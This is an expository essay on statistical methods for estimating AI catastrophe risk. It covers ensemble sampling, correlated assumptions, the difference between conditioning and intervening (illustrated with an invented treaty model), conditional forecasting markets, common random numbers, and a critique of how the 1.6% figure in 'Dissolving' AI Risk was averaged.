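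Their model is a US government exercise on terrorism insurance. Insurers had to estimate their losses if a car bomb with 100 pounds of TNT and a large quantity of radioactive caesium exploded at a particular street corner in Atlanta. The description gave the time, the wind direction and the neighbourhoods under the plume.

For AI, each round would go as follows.

1. An agency writes a detailed story of a catastrophe, including who does what and which different decisions could have prevented it.
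2. A group of underwriters estimates how often such an event would happen and how much damage it would do.
3. The underwriters also update their estimates for kinds of disaster that have actually occurred.
4. The agency combines all the estimates into a revised figure for the total risk.
5. It publishes the story and the figures.
6. It writes another story, and the process repeats.

The expected annual loss from an event is its frequency multiplied by its average damage. If the underwriters expect an event once in 200 years and estimate the damage at $50 billion, the expected loss is $250 million a year. Carpenter and colleagues also calculate how much an analyst who doesn't speculate would underestimate this loss. If the analyst had a 20% chance of thinking of the event anyway, the estimate is on average $200 million a year too low.

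They want the writers and underwriters to stay independent. This is sensible, because someone who has spent weeks making a disaster convincing is badly placed to judge how likely it is. Separating them could also reduce exaggerated fears, since underwriters may give a frightening but implausible story a very low frequency.

An analyst could use the stories to find missing parameters and treat the underwriters' figures as distributions. But an explosion at exactly that corner at 11 a.m. on a given Tuesday has almost no chance of happening, so the underwriters must estimate the frequency of a class of similar attacks. Somebody has to decide how wide that class is, and if two classes overlap, adding their losses counts some disasters twice.

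Nobody can compare the estimates with real losses. Carpenter and colleagues allow for random errors, which cancel out on average but make the total less certain. If the underwriters' estimates were all too high or all too low, the total would be wrong. The method also deliberately leaves out slow changes in risk, so it suits a sudden attack better than a gradual loss of human control.

### Drawing the worlds

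Plain random sampling draws every value independently for each world. It is simple, and its random error is easy to calculate. If the true share of worlds that end in extinction is 10%, about 95% of ensembles with 1,000 worlds will show a share between 8% and 12%. Halving that margin takes four times as many worlds.

Small random samples can leave gaps. With ten worlds, there is a 35% chance (0.9^10) that none falls in the hardest tenth of the distribution for alignment difficulty. This matters when each world takes a lot of compute to run, for example because a group of language models has to play it out.

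Latin hypercube sampling prevents such gaps. For ten worlds, the computer divides each parameter's distribution into ten slices of equal probability and draws one value from each slice. It then shuffles each parameter's ten values separately. The first value of every parameter goes into the first world, the second into the second world, and so on.

The method works best when the parameters affect the result more or less separately. It guarantees one world with very hard alignment and one with very fast progress, but they are the same world only by chance. If disaster requires both, a small ensemble can easily miss it.

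### Six conditions that may vary together

The usual sampling methods treat the parameters as independent unless the analyst specifies otherwise. This assumption can affect the results more than the distribution of any single parameter does.

Suppose a catastrophe requires six conditions, and the analyst cannot decide whether the probability of each is 0.1 or 0.9, so both values get equal weight. In each world, the computer picks one value for every condition and multiplies the six numbers to get the risk. If it picks them independently, the worlds fall into these groups.

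| Conditions at 0.9 | Share of worlds | Risk in each world | Contribution to the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.6% | 53% | 0.83 points |
| 5 | 9.4% | 5.9% | 0.55 points |
| 4 | 23.4% | 0.66% | 0.15 points |
| 3 | 31.3% | 0.07% | 0.02 points |
| 0 to 2 | 34.4% | under 0.01% | almost nothing |

The mean risk is 1.6% (0.5^6), and the median is 0.07%. One world in 64 accounts for more than half of the mean, and an ensemble of 100 random worlds has a 21% chance of containing no such world.

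In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, Bates published a real calculation of this kind, with wide uncertainty about each condition. Bates's best estimate of the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI is also about 1.6%, and Bates finds that the true risk is more likely than not below 3%. Bates acknowledges that the results hold only under quite specific structural assumptions.

Now suppose that all six conditions vary together, so every world has either six values of 0.9 or six values of 0.1. Each condition has the same distribution as before, but half of the worlds now have a 53% risk and the other half almost none. The mean risk is therefore 26.6%, 17 times as high as before.

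Changing a single distribution has comparatively little effect. If one of the six conditions were certain and the other five still varied independently, the mean would only double, to 3.1%.

Dependence can also lower the risk. If three conditions were high and three low in every world, perhaps because each danger provoked a response that reduced another, the risk would always be 0.07%. The mean risk can therefore be anywhere between 0.07% and 26.6% with the same six individual distributions.

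### Modelling common causes

Conditions often vary together because they share a cause. For example, according to the Centre for Future Generations, poor security at AI companies makes powerful open models more likely, because model weights can leak, and helps China catch up, because spies can steal research. The centre dropped security from its list of parameters because it is an upstream driver. That is reasonable when writing a few scenarios, but it removes the cause that links two of the nine remaining parameters. An analyst who sampled those two independently would get too few worlds with both widespread open models and a close race.

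The most transparent solution is to include the shared cause as a parameter. The computer first draws the state of security in each world, then draws the other two parameters from distributions that depend on it. Repeating this for every known link produces a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each parameter has a table of probabilities for every combination of its direct causes. Impossible combinations get a probability of zero, so the analyst doesn't need a separate consistency check.

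Even a moderate correlation among the six conditions can raise the mean risk substantially. Suppose half of all worlds are careless and half are careful. Each condition has an 80% chance of taking the high value in a careless world and a 20% chance in a careful one. Overall, each condition is still equally likely to be high or low, and the correlation between any two is 0.36, but the mean risk rises from 1.6% to 8.2%. The median stays at 0.07%, so an analyst who looked only at the median would miss the increase.

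When parameters seem related but nobody can name the cause, the analyst can specify correlations directly, as the AI Futures Project did for some of its parameters. With 14 parameters, this can mean estimating 91 correlations, which must be compatible with one another. For example, if two parameters both closely follow a third, they cannot move in opposite directions. Modeling a single common cause instead requires only 14 estimates, one for each parameter's link to it.

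Expert surveys contain information about dependence between parameters too, but averaging the answers to each question loses it. For example, the experts who expect the fastest progress may also expect the most difficulty with alignment. The computer can preserve this pattern by picking one expert at random for each world and using all of that expert's distributions. However, the pattern may reflect the experts' general optimism or pessimism rather than a real connection between the two parameters.

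If nobody can estimate how strong a link is, the analyst can run the ensemble with no link, a moderate link and a very strong link. For the six conditions, the mean risks would be 1.6%, 8.2% and 26.6%.

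## Pinning an assumption: filtering worlds or setting a value

Pinning a parameter is ambiguous when it depends on others. Poor security at AI companies makes a close race between countries more likely, so an analyst who keeps only the sampled worlds with a close race ends up with worse security, on average, than in the full sample. An analyst who instead sets a close race in every world leaves security unchanged. Both have pinned the same assumption, but they may find that very different shares of their worlds end in extinction.

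Filtering estimates P(Y | X = x), the probability of outcome Y among the worlds where X equals x. Setting estimates P(Y | do(X = x)), the probability of Y when something outside the model forces X to equal x. The "do" notation comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. To set a value, the program skips the step that normally determines X, writes x into every world and runs the rest of the model as usual. This can change anything X affects but leaves the distribution of X's causes as it was.

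*Causal Inference in medicine and in health policy, a summary* (2021) illustrates the difference with a barometer. Rain is likely on days when the barometer reads low, but pushing the needle down does not cause rain. Low air pressure causes both the low reading and the rain, and moving the needle does not change the pressure.

The two answers can differ greatly. In a model from *A cubical formalisation of topos causal models* (2026), a hidden cause always produces both X and Y, which never happen without it. If the cause occurs in 10% of worlds, Y happens in 100% of the worlds with X, but forcing X in every world still leaves Y at 10%. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine learning textbook, defines confounding as this kind of disagreement between the two probabilities.

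### A treaty that looks useless

Suppose alignment is hard in half of worlds and easy in the other half. Hard alignment produces more warnings, such as alarming accidents, so governments sign a treaty restraining AI development in 60% of hard worlds but only 20% of easy ones. The table below shows an ensemble of 10,000 such worlds, ignoring random error. All figures here and in the table are invented.

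| Type of world | Number | Extinction | Bad | Good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard, no treaty | 2,000 | 40% | 30% | 30% |
| Hard, treaty | 3,000 | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Easy, no treaty | 4,000 | 4% | 36% | 60% |
| Easy, treaty | 1,000 | 2% | 18% | 80% |
| All worlds | 10,000 | 15.8% | 31.2% | 53.0% |

To filter for a treaty, the analyst keeps the 4,000 worlds that have one. Humanity dies out in 600 of the hard ones and 20 of the easy ones, or 15.5% of the 4,000. Of the 6,000 worlds without a treaty, 960 end in extinction, or 16.0%. Judging by these two figures, the treaty does almost nothing to prevent extinction.

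To set a treaty, the analyst writes one into all 10,000 worlds. Half of them are still hard, so 1,000 hard worlds (20% of 5,000) and 100 easy worlds (2% of 5,000) end in extinction, or 11% overall. With the treaty removed from every world, 2,000 hard worlds and 200 easy worlds end in extinction, or 22% overall, so the treaty halves the risk.

| Pin | Worlds with hard alignment | Extinction | Bad | Good |
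|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter for a treaty | 75% | 15.5% | 27.0% | 57.5% |
| Filter for no treaty | 33% | 16.0% | 34.0% | 50.0% |
| Set a treaty | 50% | 11.0% | 24.0% | 65.0% |
| Set no treaty | 50% | 22.0% | 33.0% | 45.0% |

The second column explains the discrepancy. Filtering compares a mostly hard group of worlds that have a treaty with a mostly easy group that don't. The treaty's benefit and the harder circumstances in which governments sign it almost cancel out. If T stands for the treaty, E for extinction and a for the difficulty of alignment, the two calculations are:

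Filtering: P(E | T) = Σ P(E | T, a) × P(a | T)

Setting: P(E | do(T)) = Σ P(E | T, a) × P(a)

The sum runs over hard and easy alignment. The two lines use the same risks and differ only in their weights. Statisticians call the second line the adjustment formula. An analyst can use it to calculate the effect of a treaty from existing worlds, provided the difficulty of alignment was recorded for each one. It gives the right answer here because difficulty is the only thing in the model that influences both the treaty and extinction.

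A stronger link between danger and treaties would make the treaty look harmful under filtering. If governments signed one in 80% of hard worlds and 10% of easy ones, filtering would give 18.0% extinction with a treaty and 10.5% without, even though the treaty would still halve the risk in every kind of world. If a treaty were equally likely in hard and easy worlds, filtering and setting would agree. They also agree when the analyst pins the difficulty of alignment, because nothing else in the model causes it. Both methods then give 28% extinction if alignment is hard and 3.6% if it is easy.

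### What to infer from a treaty and what to expect from making one

Filtering suits an outside observer, such as an insurer that revises its risk estimate after learning that governments have signed a treaty. The news should raise the insurer's probability that alignment is hard from 50% to 75%. It should barely change the probability of extinction, because the treaty suggests both a greater danger and a better response to it, and these effects largely offset each other.

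A government deciding whether to make a treaty needs the figures from setting the value, 11% with a treaty and 22% without, because its decision doesn't make alignment any harder. The right comparison also depends on what would happen if it didn't act. If there is a 40% chance that other governments bring about a treaty anyway, the starting point is 15.8%, and guaranteeing a treaty lowers that by 4.8 percentage points.

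An analyst often needs both operations, usually filtering on what has already happened and then setting what somebody might do. Suppose accidents have convinced a government that alignment is 75% likely to be hard. Setting a treaty then gives a 15.5% chance of extinction, and setting no treaty gives 31%. The 15.5% is the same as in the filtered ensemble, but the government now compares it with the risk of having no treaty in the same dangerous circumstances.

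Climate modellers set a value when they feed the same emissions pathway into many models. The AI Futures Project filtered its runs, keeping those that matched a measured speed-up in AI research, which made sense because the speed-up was evidence. Forecasts "assuming no deliberate slowdown" could mean either. Filtering for no slowdown would probably select worlds in which AI caused less alarm.

Setting also has a weakness, because it assumes that a treaty imposed on governments that didn't want one works as well as a treaty they chose to sign. If imposed treaties cut the extinction risk by only a quarter, setting one in every world would give 13.4% extinction instead of 11%. An ensemble can't reveal this problem, because the treaty's effect is itself an assumption the analyst supplies.

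### The Metaculus and Future of Life Institute workshop

Most published conditional forecasts answer the filtering question. The forecasting platform Metaculus offers "conditional pairs", in which users forecast one event twice, under opposite assumptions about another. In its introductory example, someone who knew that Microsoft's search engine Bing would have at least 5% of the market in March 2024 might think Google's parent company, Alphabet, more likely to decline. That inference is sound even if Bing's gains wouldn't cause the decline, since worse search results from Google could cause both.

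In spring 2023, Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology, used conditional questions to compare AI policies. About 20 forecasters and subject experts attended a two-day workshop, and on average five or six answered each question. Metaculus advised readers not to treat the results as fully authoritative. Several of the deadlines have passed, but the forecasts are still a good example of how people turn conditional forecasts into policy advice.

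One question concerned AI agents that repeatedly improve the software built around them. The median forecast for this kind of self-improvement was 90% if APIs, the interfaces through which programs call a model, were unrestricted, and 67% if they were restricted. Metaculus concluded that raising the chance of a restriction could be a high-impact intervention for anyone worried about self-improving agents. This conclusion treats the 23-point gap as the effect of the restriction.

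The workshop's other forecasts suggest a different explanation. Participants gave a 7% chance to API restrictions by 2027, and a 5% chance to API restrictions and export controls together. The export controls would ban Americans from releasing powerful models openly. Taken literally, five in seven worlds with API restrictions also have export controls. Self-improvement had a 60% chance if both policies were in force and 90% otherwise. If API restrictions alone left the chance at 90%, the average across all worlds with API restrictions would be about 69% (5/7 × 60% + 2/7 × 90%), close to the 67% that participants gave. Most of the apparent benefit might then require both policies, which is plausible because developers cut off from an API could switch to an open model. A government that passed only API restrictions could therefore get less benefit than it expected, though with so few forecasters,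 the close match may be a coincidence.

Danger can also lead to policy, as in the treaty model. The participants gave a 30% chance of American limits on computing power by 2025 if a "moderate AI catastrophe" came first, and 10% otherwise. If the chance of such a catastrophe had been 50%, three quarters of the worlds with limits would have had one, and simply comparing them with the worlds without limits would have made the limits look less effective than they were. Such a comparison can also make limits look more effective than they are, because a government willing to limit computing power may also inspect laboratories and fund safety research, and the apparent benefit of the limits would include the benefits of those policies.

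The same caution applies to the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel. Its median expert thought rapid progress was about five times as risky as slow progress, but a law that slowed progress wouldn't necessarily cut the risk to a fifth. When progress is slow without such a law, the cause may be technical obstacles that also keep AI weak, and a law wouldn't create those obstacles.

### Informative questions and effective policies

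In the conditional trees that McCaslin and colleagues drew up for the institute, each link shows how much more or less likely one event becomes if another happens. In their example, which uses invented numbers, vaccination halves a person's risk of infection, and exposure then multiplies it by 3.5. They explain that the links need not be causal, and they did not ask the experts about causes.

They scored each question by the share of a person's uncertainty about extinction that its answer was expected to remove. Among eight superforecasters, the best of the new questions averaged 6.34%. It asked whether AI would cause large-scale deaths and the response would be ineffective. A question about limits on computing power, taken from an existing forecasting platform, averaged 0.13%.

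A score as low as 0.13% doesn't mean that a policy is ineffective. In the treaty model, making a treaty halves the risk of extinction, but learning whether there is a treaty moves the probability of extinction by at most half a percentage point. Measured by variance, learning this removes less than 0.01% of the uncertainty about extinction, while learning whether alignment is hard removes about 11%.

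The scores are meant to find early warning signs, and they suit that purpose. But a warning sign, like the barometer, can indicate a danger without causing it. Preventing a deadly AI accident is worthwhile in itself, but it may leave the underlying danger in place and remove the evidence of it.

McCaslin and colleagues have also put the extinction question on Metaculus, where the public can forecast it together with four of the indicators, each of which has a conditional pair. Only one half of each pair can be tested, because an indicator either happens or it doesn't.

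### Can conditional markets guide decisions?

Traders who can lose money have a reason to think carefully, so some people hope that markets could compare policies better than a workshop. The economist Robin Hanson recalls in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw* that he described such decision markets in 1999. He later called their use in government "futarchy". Voters would choose the goals, and conditional markets would be used to choose policies. Traders in one market would bet on the outcome if the government adopts a proposal, and traders in another would bet on the outcome if it doesn't. The government would take the option with the better forecast, and everyone in the other market would get their money back.

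The blogger Dynomight, in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, objects that these prices estimate P(A | B), whereas a decision requires P(A | do(B)). Suppose traders estimate the risk of nuclear war if President Trump orders a no-fly zone over Ukraine. They will consider both the danger of the zone itself and the fact that a president who orders one is probably inclined to take other dangerous steps. *Prediction Markets are Confounded*, an earlier post on the same problem, gives an example in which North Korea's leadership influences both an American election and the risk of a nuclear attack.

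Dynomight argues that the problem remains even if the market makes the decision, with an example of two coins. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B has a 59% chance of always landing heads, and otherwise it always lands tails. The organiser flips the coin with the higher price, pays its holders $1 for heads and refunds everyone who bet on the other. Coin A is the better choice on current information, but a trader should pay more for B if the market may learn which way B lands before it closes. If B always lands heads, its price will rise and the bet will pay. If it always lands tails, its price will collapse and the trader will get a refund.

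A user of the prediction site Manifold ran this experiment and revealed the truth about coin B a day before the end. According to *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*, traders pushed B up to about 90%. This was reasonable as a conditional forecast, because if B was flipped, it was almost certainly the coin that always lands heads. But it was far too high as a forecast of what would happen if B were flipped at once, for which the right figure was 59%.

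Hanson agrees that such prices are misleading, but blames the fact that new information arrives after traders set a price and before anyone decides. In the Manifold experiment, the prices at the close were correct, so Dynomight proposed a version in which the market closes at a random moment that may come before or after the revelation. If the close and the revelation are equally likely to come first, a fair price for coin B before the revelation is about 74 cents (0.59 ÷ 0.795). This is still above the 60 cents for coin A, so a market that closed before the revelation would pick the wrong coin. Hanson proposes opening a new market just before each possible decision, with waiting as a third option.

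*Decision Selection Bias* also recommends letting insiders trade, so that prices reflect what the decision-makers know, and randomly rejecting about 5% of the proposals that would otherwise pass. A reader asked whether traders would then have to bet specifically on the randomly rejected proposals. In the treaty model, they would. Rejecting 5% of the 4,000 treaties creates 200 worlds in which governments wanted a treaty but didn't get one. Three quarters of these worlds are hard, and 31% end in extinction, compared with 15.5% where the treaty went ahead, correctly showing that the treaty halves the risk. But if the analyst combines those 200 worlds with the other 6,000 that have no treaty, the extinction share is only 16.5%, and the effect almost disappears again.

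Changing the payouts alone doesn't help. Dynomight offers a proof that no payout rule can make traders always bet what they believe if the market refunds bets below some price. Two traders who disagree completely about the refunded cases still have the same reason to bet. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) describes a known remedy, which is to choose the action at random, with some chance for every option. A government would then occasionally have to carry out a policy it expects to be worse, which few would accept for a treaty on human survival. Dishonest trading is another risk. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) cites a finding by Othman and Sandholm that in some decision markets a fully informed trader can profit by getting a worse option chosen.

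The Manifold article describes the two-coin case as artificial and compares it to gerrymandering, a real defect that a careful designer can limit. It also reports a second experiment, in which a market beat a human player 4–3 at rock paper scissors. Luck could easily explain a result that close, and the article doesn't present it as a serious test.

Hanson's conditions are reasonable for a company that can schedule a vote, but they don't hold for a forecast made today about an AI treaty by 2030. Governments will base their decision partly on years of new evidence, some of it secret. The forecast is therefore confounded even if every forecaster is honest and well informed. Dynomight still wants more conditional markets and suggests reading their prices like observational statistics, as one piece of evidence to treat sceptically.

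### Contradictory pins

Filtering reveals when pinned assumptions contradict each other, while setting values can hide the contradiction. Suppose an analyst pins a treaty with working inspections and also pins that nobody can tell what a data centre is computing. Filtering finds no matching worlds, so the mistake is obvious. Setting overwrites both values, and the model still calculates a precise extinction share even though the world is impossible.

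Before setting several values at once, the analyst can count how often the combination occurs in the unpinned ensemble. A count of zero may mean that the values contradict each other or just that the combination is rare, so the analyst still has to work out which. A contradiction is most likely when one pinned value is a cause of another. For example, pinning "AI does all AI research" together with "software progress is slow" sets both a cause and its effect, when the model would otherwise have calculated how one affects the other.

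### Vague pins

A program cannot set "international cooperation" as a value, because the term covers several different arrangements. Participants in the Metaculus workshop alone considered several. In one of the workshop's four scenarios, a treaty bans the largest training runs, trackable chips with a remote off switch enforce it, and China complies in return for access to computing power. In another, an international organisation owns the only superintelligent system and a global agency prevents rivals. The participants also forecast a much weaker agreement, under which the United States and China would be open with each other about large training runs, and gave it a 16% chance by 2030. An analyst who pins "cooperation" without choosing between these cannot say how the assumption would affect companies, research or the risk of war.

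How an assumption comes about can also matter. *Which practical interventions does the do-operator refer to in causal inference?* (2019) uses the example of obesity and cancer. A researcher can write do(obesity = no), but nobody can change a person's weight directly. The paper proves that intervening on a cause of obesity gives the same result as setting obesity itself when, in the model, that cause affects cancer only through obesity. Exercise probably has other effects on health, so losing weight through exercise could lead to a different cancer rate than losing it through surgery. Similarly, a treaty that China signs under threat of losing its chip supply may affect the risk of war differently from one it signs voluntarily.

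The fix is to define the pin as strictly as a forecasting question. McCaslin and colleagues defined AI taking over administrative power with a list of thresholds, such as AI systems preventing at least 5% of a country's voting-age citizens from participating in a national election. A precise definition can still fail to capture the intended assumption. The workshop defined a "moderate AI catastrophe" as any disaster that led a foreign minister or other senior official from a permanent member of the UN Security Council to express concern publicly. Participants gave this an 80% chance by 2030, so filtering for it would remove few worlds, and many of the remaining ones might contain nothing that most people would call a catastrophe.

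### Pins that remove a policy's costs

An analyst who pins something that a policy would change can unknowingly make the policy look better. The workshop participants put the chance of more than ten leading AI developers in 2030 at 51% without limits on computing power and 68% with them, because limits would keep the top companies from pulling ahead. They thought the limits would probably still reduce risk overall, but more developers could mean a more intense race. An analyst who compares worlds with and without limits while holding the number of developers fixed will miss this side effect. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* gives the general rule that controlling for a step between cause and effect removes part of the effect.

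Filtering by end state can hide a harm in the same way. In the treaty model, 30% of hard worlds end badly with or without a treaty. Suppose that 30% is made up of 25% loss of control to AI and 5% permanent dictatorship without a treaty, and 10% and 20% with one, because the treaty gives a few governments power over all advanced AI. An analyst who wants to concentrate on AI risk might keep only the worlds without a dictatorship. Among those worlds, bad outcomes fall from 26% without a treaty to 12.5% with one, even though the treaty leaves the total across all hard worlds at 30%.

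For this reason, analysts should be wary of phrases such as "assuming governments remain democratic" or "assuming the economy keeps growing." A policy on AI could affect either condition, even though both sound like background. Before pinning such a condition, the analyst should check whether the policy can affect it in the model. If it can't, but a real policy plausibly could, then the model was already leaving out a possible harm of the policy before the condition was pinned.

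### Filters that leave few worlds

Every additional filter discards worlds. If an analyst pins five independent assumptions and each is true in half of the worlds, only about 312 of 10,000 remain (10,000 ÷ 2^5). In a sample of that size, a true extinction share of 16% would usually appear as between 12% and 20%. Keeping 10,000 worlds after filtering would require starting with 320,000. More worlds remain if the assumptions tend to occur together, and fewer if they conflict.

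A single filter causes the same problem when the policy is unlikely. By the workshop's estimates, filtering for API restrictions would leave 700 of 10,000 worlds, and filtering for both restrictions and export controls would leave 500. Numerical parameters are harder still, since almost no run will have a research speed-up of exactly 1.7. The analyst has to accept a range around the target, and widening it to keep more runs weakens the assumption. Even 10,000 worlds may be too few to measure a small difference. In the treaty model, random error could easily reverse the gap between 15.5% and 16.0%.

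Setting a value keeps all 10,000 worlds but estimates a different quantity from filtering. The analyst can convert the set result into the filtered one by weighting. The program sets a treaty in every world, then weights each world by the chance that governments would have signed one there, which is 0.6 if alignment is hard and 0.2 if it is easy. The 1,000 hard and 100 easy worlds that end in extinction then count as 620 out of a weighted total of 4,000, which gives the filtered answer of 15.5%. This method uses every world, but if the weights are very uneven, a few heavily weighted worlds will determine the result, and the estimate will be as unreliable as one from a small filtered sample.

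## Reading the spread of outcomes

An ensemble produces two distributions that people often confuse. The end-state distribution gives the shares of worlds that end well, badly or in extinction, as in "20% of worlds end in extinction." The risk distribution shows how the probability of extinction varies with the assumptions, as in "In 20% of worlds, the risk of extinction is above one third." The second statement doesn't give an overall probability of extinction.

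### From risks to end states

A parameter set, written θ (theta), is one complete choice of values for the named assumptions. Chance events can make two runs with the same θ end differently, so each parameter set has its own probability of extinction, p(θ). The invented treaty model has four parameter sets. In this model, extinction and a treaty are both more likely if alignment is hard.

| Parameter set | Share of worlds | Extinction risk, p(θ) | Contribution to the total |
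|---|---|---|---|
| Hard alignment, no treaty | 20% | 40% | 8.0 points |
| Hard alignment, treaty | 30% | 20% | 6.0 points |
| Easy alignment, no treaty | 40% | 4% | 1.6 points |
| Easy alignment, treaty | 10% | 2% | 0.2 points |
| All worlds | 100% | | 15.8% |

The overall probability of extinction, P, is the average of these risks, with each parameter set weighted by how often it occurs:

P = E[p(θ)]

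E[ ] means the average over all parameter sets, and the end-state distribution contains only this average. The risk is 4% or less in half of the parameter sets, and the other half contributes 14 of the 15.8 percentage points of average risk.

You can't work backward from the share of extinct worlds to the risk under each parameter set. A 15.8% share could also come from a model in which every parameter set has a 15.8% risk of extinction, or from one in which 15.8% of the sets make extinction certain and the rest rule it out. A chart of end states would look the same in all three cases. Finding out which parameter set is true wouldn't help predict extinction in the equal-risk model, but it would settle the question in the model with certain outcomes.

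An analyst needs p(θ) for each parameter set to see the risk distribution. In a probability tree, multiplying along the branches gives it exactly. In a simulation with chance events, a single run shows only whether humanity died out in that run, so the analyst has to repeat it with the same parameter values and different random draws. *A stochastic dose-response framework for environmentally persistent pathogens* (2026) uses this procedure for a disease model and averages the repeated runs to get an estimate for each parameter set.

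Running each parameter set too few times makes the risks look more varied than they are. A parameter set with a true risk of 20% has an 11% chance of producing no extinctions in ten runs (0.8^10), so the analyst might mistake it for a safe one. In the treaty model, the true risks have a standard deviation of 14 percentage points, but estimates from ten runs each would have a standard deviation of about 18.

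### How precise is the percentage?

Two ensembles from the same model give slightly different shares because the computer draws different worlds. The standard error measures the typical size of this sampling error. For a share P from n independent runs, it is:

standard error = √(P × (1 − P) ÷ n)

If the true share of runs ending in extinction is 15.8%, the standard error is 1.2 percentage points for 1,000 runs and 0.4 points for 10,000. About 95% of ensembles give a share within two standard errors of the true one. An ensemble of 1,000 runs would therefore usually show between 13.5% and 18.1%, a range too wide for reporting two decimal places to be useful.

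The formula fails when no run ends in extinction, because it then gives an error of zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no extinctions in n runs is (1 − p)^n, which is still 5% when p is about 3/n. A thousand runs without an extinction are compatible with a rate of up to about 0.3%, and 10,000 with a rate of up to about 0.03%. For an outcome as serious as extinction, an analyst should report that upper limit instead of zero.

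The runs also have to be independent. Suppose the analyst draws 100 parameter sets at random and runs each one 100 times. The standard error of the overall share across these 10,000 runs is about 1.4 points, worse than for 1,000 runs with fresh parameter values each time. The 100 sets may by chance include too many hard worlds, and repeating them doesn't correct that. Repeated runs are still useful for measuring the risk for each set.

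More runs reduce only sampling error. If the risk in hard worlds without a treaty should have been 60% instead of 40%, the correct total would be 19.8%. A larger ensemble would still converge on 15.8%, and its smaller standard error would make that estimate look more accurate than it is.

### Comparing policies on the same random draws

To estimate a policy's effect, an analyst subtracts the share of runs that reach an outcome without the policy from the share that reach it with the policy, and both shares have sampling error. In the treaty model, 11% of worlds end in extinction when all of them have a treaty, compared with 22% when none do. If each figure comes from 1,000 separate runs, the 11-point difference has a standard error of 1.6 points.

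Running every world twice on the same random draws, once with the treaty and once without, is more efficient. Modellers call this common random numbers. Suppose the computer draws a number between 0 and 1 for each world, and humanity dies out if the number is below the risk. In a hard world, the risk is 20% with a treaty and 40% without. A draw of 0.1 means extinction either way, a draw of 0.3 means extinction only without the treaty, and a draw of 0.7 means survival either way. Out of 10,000 worlds, on average 1,100 end in extinction under both policies, another 1,100 end in extinction only without the treaty, and humanity survives under both in the remaining 7,800.

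The gain in precision follows from the variance of a difference. If A and B are the outcomes of a world under the two policies, then:

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 × Cov(A, B)

The covariance, Cov(A, B), is zero for separate runs and positive when the same draws tend to produce the same ending under both policies. In the treaty model, sharing the draws reduces the standard error from 1.6 to 1.0 points. With separate runs, the analyst would need about 2,750 worlds for each policy to reach the same precision.

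Shared draws help more when the effect is small. A policy that reduced every risk by a tenth would lower extinction from 22% to 19.8%, and measuring that change equally precisely with separate draws would take about 15 times as many runs. Klein, Abeysuriya and colleagues (2024), in *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers*, report savings of more than tenfold in some of their disease models. They also warn that, without shared draws, a purely beneficial measure such as a vaccine can appear to increase the burden of disease.

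Starting both runs from the same random seed is often not enough. A seed fixes the sequence of random numbers, but not what the program uses each number for. Buffalo, Pearson and Klein (2026), in *Realizing Common Random Numbers*, illustrate this with a placebo vaccine. The vaccine never works, but the program still draws one extra number per recipient to check whether it does, so every later event gets a different number than it did in the run without the vaccine. In a model of AI futures, a treaty might add a draw for whether a government cheats, and the number that would have determined whether a laboratory has an accident might then determine the result of an election.

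Buffalo and colleagues solve this by calculating each random number from the seed and a fixed label for the event, for example "accident, company 3, 2031". The accident then gets the same number however many other events came before it. Their placebo also makes a good test. If a policy that adds random draws but changes nothing else alters the results, the program isn't matching its draws correctly. (Passing the test doesn't prove that it is.)

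Mismatched draws reduce precision but don't bias the average of a large ensemble. They also make it meaningless to compare one world with its counterpart and conclude that a treaty saved it. Even with matched draws, that conclusion depends on the model. The simple rule above assumes that a treaty never causes extinction in a world that would have survived without one, but a real treaty might prevent a catastrophe in some worlds and provoke a war in others.

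### The survey behind "Dissolving" AI Risk

The best-known analysis of a risk distribution in this field is *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, for which Bates surveyed 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk, 14 of whom described themselves as at least marginally expert. The survey followed Carlsmith's chain of premises, but it assumed that somebody invents artificial general intelligence (AGI) and set no deadline. It also counted only catastrophes from AI that is out of control, so it added a step in which nobody deliberately orders the AI to do something catastrophic.

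| Step, given AGI and all the earlier steps | All respondents | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| People have strong incentives to build and use AGI | 97.2% | 95.1% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive | 72.8% | 75.6% |
| Nobody deliberately gives AGI a catastrophic task | 62.5% | 69.3% |
| AGI gains the power to cause a lot of damage | 85.1% | 85.9% |
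| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 57.0% | 75.9% |
| The result is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% | 91.1% |
| Product of the six | 18.7% | 29.6% |
| Answer when asked directly about the whole risk | 23.2% | 39.1% |

A single multiplication doesn't show how much the respondents disagreed. Bates therefore had a computer pick one respondent's answer at random for each of the six steps, often mixing answers from different people, and multiply the six numbers. Doing this 5,000 times gave 5,000 estimates of the risk.

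The risk was below 1% in 33.2% of these simulations, below 3% in about half, and above 35% in 7.6%. Bates concluded that we probably live in a low-risk world, and gave 1.6% as the best single estimate of the risk. Each simulation is a parameter set with its own probability of catastrophe and does not determine whether a catastrophe happens, so the 33.2% is not the share of futures in which humanity is safe.

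The distribution leans towards low risks because one low number in a product sharply reduces the result, and high numbers cannot reverse this. Four draws of 60% and one of 10% multiply to about 1.3%, and a sixth draw of 100% leaves that unchanged. Low results are therefore common, and a few high ones account for much of the average, as in the earlier example of six conditions with values of 0.1 or 0.9.

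The essay won a third prize in a 2023 Open Philanthropy contest. Schukraft writes in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* that the judges did not endorse every argument and conclusion in the winning entries. Critics had already accepted that the distribution was interesting, but they disputed the 1.6% figure.

### The dispute over the average

The headline figure of 1.6% is a geometric mean of odds. To calculate it, the analyst converts each probability p into odds, p ÷ (1 − p), multiplies all n odds together, takes the nth root and converts the result back into a probability. For risks of 1% and 50%, this method gives about 9%, whereas the ordinary (arithmetic) mean is 25.5%. The arithmetic mean of the 5,000 simulations is about 9.6%, six times the headline figure.

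Critics argued that bets and policies should be based on the arithmetic mean, and they are right, because the overall probability, P = E[p(θ)], is an arithmetic mean. If 7.6% of the simulations have a risk above 35%, the overall probability cannot be 1.6%, because those simulations alone contribute at least 2.7 percentage points (0.076 × 0.35).

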